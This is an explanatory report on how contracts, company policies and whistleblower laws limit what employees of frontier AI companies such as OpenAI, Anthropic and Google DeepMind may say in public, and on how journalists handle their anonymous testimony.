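# What employees of AI companies are barred from saying in public, and how their anonymous testimony is handled

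## Who is kept from speaking, and why the evidence is hard to get

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, restrict what their workers may say in public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, do so through contracts and internal policies, and people who have worked at each also describe a fear of retaliation. Some of the restrictions protect trade secrets, as is routine at technology companies. Others go much further. Some workers have promised never to criticise their employer, even after leaving, and some have promised not to reveal that they made such a promise.

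These limits matter because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside AI companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2024, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the capabilities and risks of their systems. It also argued that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The Information reported in 2026 that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both protect whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and other companies had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets.

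### Four groups of workers

Current employees see the newest models, but their employer can fire them for talking. Former employees no longer run that risk, but promises they made to the company can still bind them, and some still hold vested equity (shares or share-like units they have already earned). The signatures on *A Right to Warn* reflect this difference. Seven people signed by name, and six of them had left the company they listed. The seventh, Neel Nanda, was still at Google DeepMind. The four signatories still at OpenAI were all among the six who signed as "Anonymous".

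Contractors work for an AI company without being on its staff. Data workers label, write or rate material for AI systems, usually as employees of a supplier or on contracts of their own. The organisation that can end a data worker's job is therefore often not the AI company whose secrets the worker might reveal, which complicates where to complain. OpenAI (2026) applies its Raising Concerns Policy to employees, agents, interns, its "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to it. But it asks members of the extended workforce to take concerns about misconduct to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. OpenAI does not define "extended workforce" in the policy, so it is unclear whether the term includes a rater hired by a supplier's subcontractor.

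The general definition of personnel in OpenAI's policy does not include former employees. An appendix for the European Union extends the protections, as far as EU law requires, to former employees, job applicants, contractors and subcontractors.

### Three promises

A confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, is a contract in which a worker promises not to disclose the company's non-public information. An engineer who leaks an unpublished test result breaks this promise whether the result is excellent or terrible.

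A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover opinions and facts that anyone could look up. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story of the exit agreement that OpenAI then used, said a former employee might breach it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was low-quality, an example that Whistleblower Network News repeats. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* relays a Washington Post report of November 2026 that some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain also have contracts barring them from criticising their company, in their case for life. Google did not change existing contracts, but an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and a spokesperson said that new hires no longer get the post-employment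 part.

A confidentiality agreement already covers criticism based on what a worker saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who is now head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post. Removing the clause therefore frees people to say what they think of a company's published work, but the confidentiality agreement still stops them from describing an unpublished safety test.

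The remaining promise is to keep quiet about the agreement itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now, two more speak out* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement "with non-disclosure about the agreement itself". Of all the promises, this one makes it hardest to find out what the rules are. A person under an ordinary NDA can at least answer "I can't discuss that, I signed something", but under a secrecy term like this, even that answer may be a breach.

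### Telling an authority and telling the public

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation, whether to managers, an authority or the public. Public comment is anything a worker says to the press, on social media, in a paper or in an open letter. An employee's warning to a newspaper is both, and this overlap causes much of the confusion, because lawmakers and companies care a good deal about who receives the information.

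OpenAI's policy says personnel are "always free" to report concerns to an outside authority, a term that covers regulators, law enforcement and Congress, without telling the company first, but it lists "media leaks" among its examples of misconduct. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and said that current and former employees are still prohibited from revealing secrets because its technology has implications for US national security. The exception is a protected disclosure, a report that the law shields from punishment. An employee's account of a model's failure could therefore be protected in a letter to the California Attorney General but count as misconduct in an email to a reporter.

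European law gives somewhat more protection to workers who speak to the press. According to OpenAI's summary, it may protect workers who go public if they have already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence.

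*A Right to Warn* objected that ordinary whistleblower protection centres on illegal activity, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated. It accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body, workers should use that channel before going public. It asked that workers remain free to go to the public until such a channel existed.

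Workers can speak most freely through channels whose contents the public is least likely to see, which makes the subject hard to study from outside. Whistleblower Network News notes, for instance, that a worker can file a confidential and anonymous complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission through a lawyer. That may be the wisest course for the worker, but the public learns nothing from the complaint unless the agency acts in public or someone discloses it.

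### On the record, on background, off the record

Workers who do talk to reporters usually settle first how the reporter may use what they say. News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* sets out the definitions of the Associated Press, the news agency. Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that a company released a model before finishing its safety tests:

- On the record, the reporter may publish this and quote the engineer by name.
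- On background, the reporter may publish it on negotiated conditions, generally with a description in place of the name ("a person who worked on the release").
- On deep background, the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to anyone.
- Off the record, the reporter may not publish it, but may use the knowledge to get the same fact confirmed elsewhere.

Other news organisations define the terms differently. Some say "not for attribution" where the Associated Press says "on background", and some treat those as two separate arrangements. An engineer who asks for "background" without agreeing with the reporter on what it means may be surprised by how the published article describes them.

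An anonymous source usually means a person whose name is withheld from readers but normally known to the reporter and usually to at least one editor. An unidentified source is someone whose identity is unknown even to whoever publishes the claim, such as a caller who refuses to give a name or a social media account whose owner says only that they work at an AI company. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources*, written mainly by Steve Buttry, advises journalists to avoid the word "anonymous" because it is misleading, since few news stories, if any, rest on people whom the journalist cannot identify. It would let a reporter use an unidentified tip only as a starting point. The Associated Press likewise bans its journalists from quoting social media posts when they do not know who the poster is. Some open letters use verified anonymous signatures, which organisers publish without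 a name after checking that the signer works at the company.

The Associated Press also restricts anonymous material to information, excluding opinion and speculation, and Buttry argued that the value of an opinion depends entirely on who holds it. The rule is sensible, but a researcher whose non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company under their own name will have trouble getting the same criticism published anonymously. Anonymous sources can most easily get inside facts into print, and those are exactly what the confidentiality agreement covers. Press reports will therefore tend to contain leaked events and documents, and little of what cautious insiders think about matters that are already public.

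### What silence can mean

The people who best know the rules on what AI company employees can say in public may have promised not to describe them. Most employees say nothing critical in public, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are satisfied, afraid, or barred by contract from speaking. Their silence is evidence that they are satisfied only if dissatisfied employees would probably have spoken up.

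On the day *A Right to Warn* came out, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that the charges seemed thin. The only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. One explanation, which Newton took from the letter, was that agreements forbade the signatories to say more. But Newton also observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content, and that the vast majority had threatened to quit in 2023 unless the company's ousted chief executive, Sam Altman, came back. Even that support is hard to interpret because, as Newton added, the employees' equity stood to be worth millions under a more commercial OpenAI.

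The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* invited former OpenAI employees who were free of any non-disparagement promise to say so publicly, so that readers could learn something from who stayed silent. If Bob and Joe report that OpenAI has released them and Alice does not, readers have more reason to suspect that she is still bound. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If such an order arrives, the company deletes the statement, and readers can infer why. By the post's count, over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, and only five had publicly reported a release.

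The responses showed that the inference was weak. The post had at first named several former safety and policy employees who might be under the agreement, but three of them then reported that they had never signed it. Another, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, had been released by email and wanted to acknowledge it, but noticed that the release did not lift the duty to keep the agreement itself secret. This person said nothing in public until OpenAI's human resources department gave permission. Until then, outsiders could not tell that OpenAI had freed this person to criticise it.

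Barnes, who had signed, recalled no decision that fear of financial penalties had affected. Barnes had probably been influenced by wanting to be known for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would keep sharing confidential information. Barnes thought the larger forces holding back criticism were confidentiality agreements, the informal power of companies (which might become less willing to collaborate on research, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues), and researchers' preference for being neutral experts rather than advocates. A researcher who stays silent for that last reason may be neither content nor afraid.

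Workers may not know their own contract terms, either. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind, told the BBC in October 2026 about the lifetime ban on criticism in her contract. Current staff in Britain checked their contracts only after she spoke, and found similar clauses, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Others know about the clause and doubt that a court would uphold it, but keep quiet anyway. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and one Google DeepMind employee who thought the ban unenforceable still expected it to intimidate colleagues. This is usually called a chilling effect, in which people stay silent about permitted matters because they fear punishment or the rules are unclear. Google says that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that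 staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

Asking the companies directly does not always help. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers, campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have updated their policies since the campaign began, and OpenAI published its policy in January 2026.

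Employees who talk to reporters are likely to be unusually worried, angry or free to speak. Satisfied engineers have little reason to contact a reporter, and a mortgage and unsold equity give dissatisfied ones good reason to stay quiet. The accounts that reporters receive can therefore be accurate without being typical.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence get past the silence, each in part:

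- Contracts and company policies give the exact wording of what workers promise, though seldom how strictly a company enforces it.
- Statutes and regulations settle what a worker may disclose regardless of any contract.
- Testimony under the speaker's own name lets readers judge what that person was in a position to see.
- Press reports that draw on anonymous sources can bring out what current staff know, but readers have to trust the reporter's checking.
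- Past anonymous claims about AI models, compared with what companies later released or confirmed, give a rough idea of how much weight a new claim deserves.
- Open letters with verified anonymous signatures, a form that AI workers used in 2026, give a minimum number of staff willing to back a statement.
- Interviews, surveys and case studies by researchers can reach contented workers as well as critics, and can ask them all the same questions.
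- Accounts from contractors and data workers describe labour that a company's own engineers may never see, under agreements that a supplier may have written.

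## The written rules: contracts and company policies

The most detailed evidence of what an AI company has asked its workers to promise comes from hundreds of pages of OpenAI documents that Vox, an American news site, obtained in May 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported on 17 May that departing employees had to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Vox published a second article on 22 May, along with copies of the exit papers.

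### What a departing OpenAI employee received

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 received two documents. The first was a letter about final pay, health insurance and equity. OpenAI was a private company that often paid its staff mostly in equity, held as "units" in a separate holding company. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told the employee to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep any vested units. The second was the agreement, titled General Release, which became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

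A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. The General Release contained a very broad one, covering everything from unpaid bonuses to discrimination and claims under whistleblowing laws. It also contained several promises about speech:

- The employee would make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise extended to statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, equity holders and lawyers. It had no exception for true statements and no end date.
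- The employee would "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement secret, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If the employee's mother mentioned the terms to a neighbour, the employee was liable.
- The employee would keep OpenAI's proprietary information confidential. This meant trade secrets, but also "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".

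In return for these promises, the employee kept their vested equity. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees.

The agreement was so unusual because OpenAI was offering departing staff something they had already earned, their vested equity, in exchange for signing. Companies often offer extra pay for a similar signature, and someone who would rather speak freely can turn the money down. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

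It is also unclear whether OpenAI could make the equity depend on silence. According to the letter, the terms of employees' units required them to sign a release of claims, which an employee could read as only a promise not to sue. A court might have disagreed with that reading, and an employee with one week and no lawyer would have struggled to argue for it.

The General Release still allowed employees to give information to state and federal agencies, take part in collective action protected by labour law, and speak about sexual harassment unless they were the accused. But they gave up any money they might receive from an agency's case. Whistleblowers later complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

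When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, learned that not signing "could impact your equity". According to Vox, most people gave in and signed.

After one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers with a different threat, that anyone who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. In a tender offer, a company lets staff sell their shares. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for one because the shares do not trade on an open market. The employee would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken anything back.

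### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Piper defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans).

A forum user, simeon_c, suggested that donors should reward Kokotajlo for refusing, and asked how much money he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family had left, but did not give a dollar total.

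The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still applied, so refusing the exit agreement preserved only his right to criticise the company on the basis of public information. He wrote that he wanted to keep that ability for the future, but was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

Most people would find that a hard trade. An employee who leaves on good terms loses nothing immediate by signing, and may only find a reason to object years later, when the company does something new. Some of the people who signed therefore had no complaint at the time but may have one now.

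### The reversal

OpenAI changed its position within a week. After Piper's first article appeared, a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." People close to OpenAI told her that, as they understood it, the policy had changed.

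On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it and should have. Davies (2024) reported in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* that Altman invited worried former employees to contact him.

On 22 and 23 May the company went further, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the promises they had made. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quotes OpenAI's message to them, in which the company promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". That wording also covers people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose his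 equity, could keep it.

The documents make it hard to believe that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the terms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, but he had signed the exit letter himself. Altman signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, and Vox found that they let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman may not have read every clause, but when Vox asked how the terms had got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known.

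Many of these documents had an idealistic stated purpose. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) concerns one of the equity companies named in the exit letter and has the same April date. It opens with a notice that OpenAI's mission takes precedence over profit. A person close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put that mission first had instead created several ways to retaliate against critics.

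Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former employees, but not those whose non-disparagement terms were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher, guessed that this exception applied to the group who had left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Piper thought it also applied to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. If they are right, the exception was small but included some of the people who had known the company best.

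In May 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This was not a promise to let everyone sell. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote that OpenAI still had the power to block sales in July 2025 and had not disavowed it. Gwern also wrote that OpenAI had refused to promise not to confiscate equity, which is hard to reconcile with the message of May 2024. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it.

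### Anthropic's severance terms

At least one company besides OpenAI had secret non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, accused Anthropic of using them. He said he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He did not know of any case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

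Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had been removing these terms since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against someone who raised safety concerns.

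McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the agreements themselves. A former employee who left in mid-2022 disputed this, saying their agreement had been very explicit that its existence was secret. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements and was saying only that everyone could now talk about them. It released this person from the whole agreement. But its general promise covered only safety concerns, and the former employee said the company's position on other people's agreements remained unclear.

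The number of people who signed is uncertain. Companies typically offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, and another former employee, who left Anthropic in mid-2023, said the company never offered them one.

OpenAI's terms put far more money at risk than Anthropic's. Refusing a typical severance agreement would mean losing weeks or months of extra pay, but people who refused OpenAI's believed they could lose most of what they owned. Anthropic's terms may also have come from a standard form. A startup founder who joined the discussion had received severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause. That makes a deliberate plan to silence people less likely, but outsiders still had no way to know that Anthropic had paid for a former employee's silence.

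### Rules for current staff

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was in papers the company presented to departing employees, not in their employment contracts. A confidentiality agreement applied from the start of employment, and the General Release left it fully in force. A former employee who signed the release also needed written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before disclosing proprietary information. This amounted to a prepublication review of any article or paper that drew on such information.

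OpenAI also has rules about what staff may look at. When it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it cited its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The researchers dispute the grounds for their dismissal. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their statement that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had told an executive about accidentally clicking on a sensitive email. By restricting what workers see, rules like this also limit what they could later reveal.

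Employees seem to have had more freedom to share opinions than internal information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reproduces posts that the three wrote on X while still at the company. Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Tomek Korbak was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. A researcher could apparently tell the public that the company was heading for disaster, but could not give a reporter the unpublished test results behind that view, because OpenAI treats media leaks as misconduct.

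Anthropic had a whistleblowing procedure for one kind of problem by July 2024. It lets staff report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. An Anthropic employee explained how it worked:

1. The worker opens a two-page policy that sets out its scope, who it covers and how to report.
2. A link leads to an outside company's anonymous reporting platform, which the worker can reach from a personal device or even after leaving.
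3. The worker describes the concern, can upload documents, and receives a random password for checking replies.
4. The report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish. A worker who does not trust the officer can send it to the board instead.

The contact on the board was Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei. Participants in the discussion objected that a worker with a complaint about him needed someone outside the family, and the employee agreed to suggest adding another board member. A harder problem is that a report can reveal who wrote it by including facts that only one person could know. The employee said the company could do little about this beyond its commitment not to retaliate. Strict limits on access to information make the problem worse, because if only four people have read a test result, an anonymous complaint about it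 must have come from one of them.

US companies also usually observe a quiet period around a share offering, limiting public statements that might look like promotion of the shares. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. During its offering, Anthropic told some of the banks to put no more than four bankers on the deal, which one person familiar with the matter attributed to fear of leaks (Khaleej Times, *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*, 2026).

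Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes a rule that limits when staff can sell shares, not what they can say. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date well before each sale. The rule is partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive business information with staff without worrying that someone will trade on it, so employees may learn more than they otherwise would. A listing also weakens the kind of threat OpenAI made in 2024, because people who can sell on the open market do not need an invitation to a tender offer.

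### Counting who was free

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the post that invited former staff to say if they were free of the non-disparagement terms, counts seven people who had publicly reported that they were. Kokotajlo was one. Others had never signed the agreement or never received it.

How much we can infer from someone's continued silence depends on how often people who are free to speak do so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people signed and the company later released 80 of them. Before anyone speaks, a given person has a 20% chance of still being bound.

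| Invented case | Released and say so | Released but silent | Still bound, so silent | Share of silent people still bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten released people speaks | 8 | 72 | 20 | 22% |
| Nine in ten released people speak | 72 | 8 | 20 | 71% |

In the first case, a person's silence only slightly raises the chance that they are bound, from 20% to 22%. In the second case, it raises the chance to 71%.

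OpenAI's former staff look much more like the first case. Five of more than 500 possible signers publicly reported being released. That could mean OpenAI had released almost nobody, or that it had released nearly everyone and about 99% of them kept quiet. Hilton, who had been released, thought people had ordinary reasons to keep quiet: some legal risk remained, some people were still deciding what to say, and most did not want to criticise a former employer or join a controversy.

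Piper had better evidence. She commented under the post that she had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and that all of them later told her OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, the chance that six people picked at random would all have been released is about 1.6%. If it had released 90%, the chance is 53%. Six such reports are therefore good evidence that the release was wide, but they could easily miss a minority who were still bound. Piper's contacts were not a random sample, though she saw no common feature that would have let OpenAI single them out. She added that people who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email but could get a release by asking, so someone who never asked might still be bound even though OpenAI had not refused to release them.

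The post expresses some doubt, calling it strange that so few people in prominent policy and safety jobs had confirmed their release, since they have more reason than most to show that they can judge OpenAI freely.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. Competitors and foreign governments would gain from knowing how a company trains its models. People who mean harm could also use some technical details, and OpenAI cited safety when it stopped publishing its models openly years ago. Trust among colleagues matters too, because researchers will be less candid about a model's failures if they expect to read their messages in a newspaper. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, it described the handling of sensitive information as a matter of trust "essential to our work".

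These reasons do little to support a ban on criticism. A former employee can call a published safety report careless without revealing a training method or a private conversation. One commenter under simeon_c's post had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements at least three times, once just to give a talk at its office, and thought them entirely reasonable because they left people free to discuss anything they learned elsewhere. The commenter thought non-disparagement agreements were much worse, and that signing a secret one should probably disqualify a person from any role in which others might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

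In the discussion of Anthropic, the startup founder gave a separate argument for non-disparagement clauses. A dismissed employee may tell a distorted or incomplete story in public, and the company often cannot answer without revealing confidential facts about other people or risking a lawsuit. This is a real problem for employers, but OpenAI's clause also applied to people who had resigned voluntarily, and it had no exception for accurate criticism.

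Critics who accept confidentiality and object only to non-disparagement may be conceding more than they realise. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's statement that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. The public has an interest in knowing this, and it gives competitors little technical help. Yet under the General Release, "staffing" counted as proprietary information. A former employee who had signed it, and whom OpenAI had since released only from non-disparagement, could not have been sure whether saying the same thing was a breach.

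Another commenter under simeon_c's post reported meeting many people who were unsure what their agreements covered and so shared almost nothing about the company. Narrower definitions of confidential information would help, but removing non-disparagement clauses does not narrow those definitions.

### From wording to enforcement

OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, and no document or former employee in Vox's reporting contradicts this. The threat still frightened some people into complying, but it had little effect on others. Beth Barnes, for example, was not swayed by fear of penalties. She had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

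Written rules also leave managers considerable discretion. The holding company's documents let OpenAI decide who could sell, but Vox could not establish who had authorised the message telling a former employee he would be excluded. The dispute over the October 2026 dismissals also concerns what the written rules left open. OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that their former colleagues no longer knew where they stood.

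## What the law lets staff say despite a contract

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, anonymous OpenAI employees complained about the company's confidentiality agreements to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment fraud. According to a summary by Nicodemus, who edits the trade publication Compliance Week, the employees said the agreements "prohibited and discouraged" them from reporting securities violations to federal regulators. They said the agreements also made them give up any reward for such a report and tell the company about their contacts with regulators.

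### The rule behind the complaint

The letter invoked SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a person breaks the rule, even if the SEC finds nobody who stayed silent. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without approval, although it knew of nobody the warning had stopped.

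The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A worker who expects never to be hired in the industry again may not report without the prospect of that money.

OpenAI's exit agreement supports part of the complaint, because it waived any reward for reporting to agencies. It did allow the reports themselves, but the employees may have had other OpenAI agreements in mind. The SEC had already penalised another private company, the energy firm Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that let departing staff file complaints but made them waive the reward.

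OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The reply did not address the point about rewards, which concerned a different clause. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC does not normally confirm its investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated the agreements and found too little to act on, or never opened a case.

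Even a complete win for the employees would have freed them to speak only to the SEC, and only about possible securities violations. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has nothing to report under Rule 21F-17 unless the company has misled investors, for instance by claiming to have run safety tests that it hadn't.

### Other federal law

The US Constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government and does not stop a private company from firing someone for giving an interview. Workers have to rely on statutes, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Separate laws protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and these generally do not cover warnings about AI safety.

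Two securities laws protect workers from retaliation, but they differ on whom the worker must tell. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects workers from retaliation only after they have reported to the SEC. If an OpenAI employee tells only a manager about a misleading statement to investors and is fired for it, Dodd-Frank does not protect them.

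The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects workers and contractors from liability under trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection does not stop a company from firing them, and it does not cover someone whose concern involves no violation.

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees who are not supervisors the right to act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to the press. It does not cover independent contractors. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that merely offering covered employees a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms was unlawful, though a later board can overturn that decision.

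Staff have much weaker protection when they criticise the product. In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. AI engineers who jointly tell a reporter that they are working unsafe hours have a good claim to protection, but if they say only that the model is unsafe, their case looks much closer to that of the technicians.

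### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from using a contract or policy to stop covered employees from making certain reports, and from retaliating against those who make them. Employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern either a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

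Those last words narrow the protection a great deal. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
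- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a billing engineer who happens to see an alarming test result probably does not, and neither does a contractor. California's general whistleblower statute covers ordinary employees as well, but only for reports of suspected violations of law.

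Larger developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Compared with the older statutes, SB 53 makes it easier for a safety researcher to report a danger that no law forbids, as long as the danger is very large.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so workers depend on the state's general labour law, which is broader than SB 53. That law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not anything illegal has happened. Sayidali and colleagues single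 out New York because most states protect only reports of legal violations.

Before going to a public body, a New York worker must normally try to raise the matter with a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix it. The law waives this requirement in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. The RAISE Act may help indirectly, because a company that hides an incident will be breaking the law, and reporting a breach of law is the easiest kind of whistleblowing to protect.

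### The European Union and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, freelancers, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to remove these rights. Workers may report to an authority without telling the company first. For general-purpose models, the authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025.

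In practice, the directive may protect much the same disclosures as New York's rule, even though it covers breaches of law rather than dangers as such. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous will often also have grounds to suspect that the developer has not reduced the risk enough. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, and it requires only reasonable suspicion. But an engineer who believes that the company has complied fully and that the AI Act is too weak has no breach to report.

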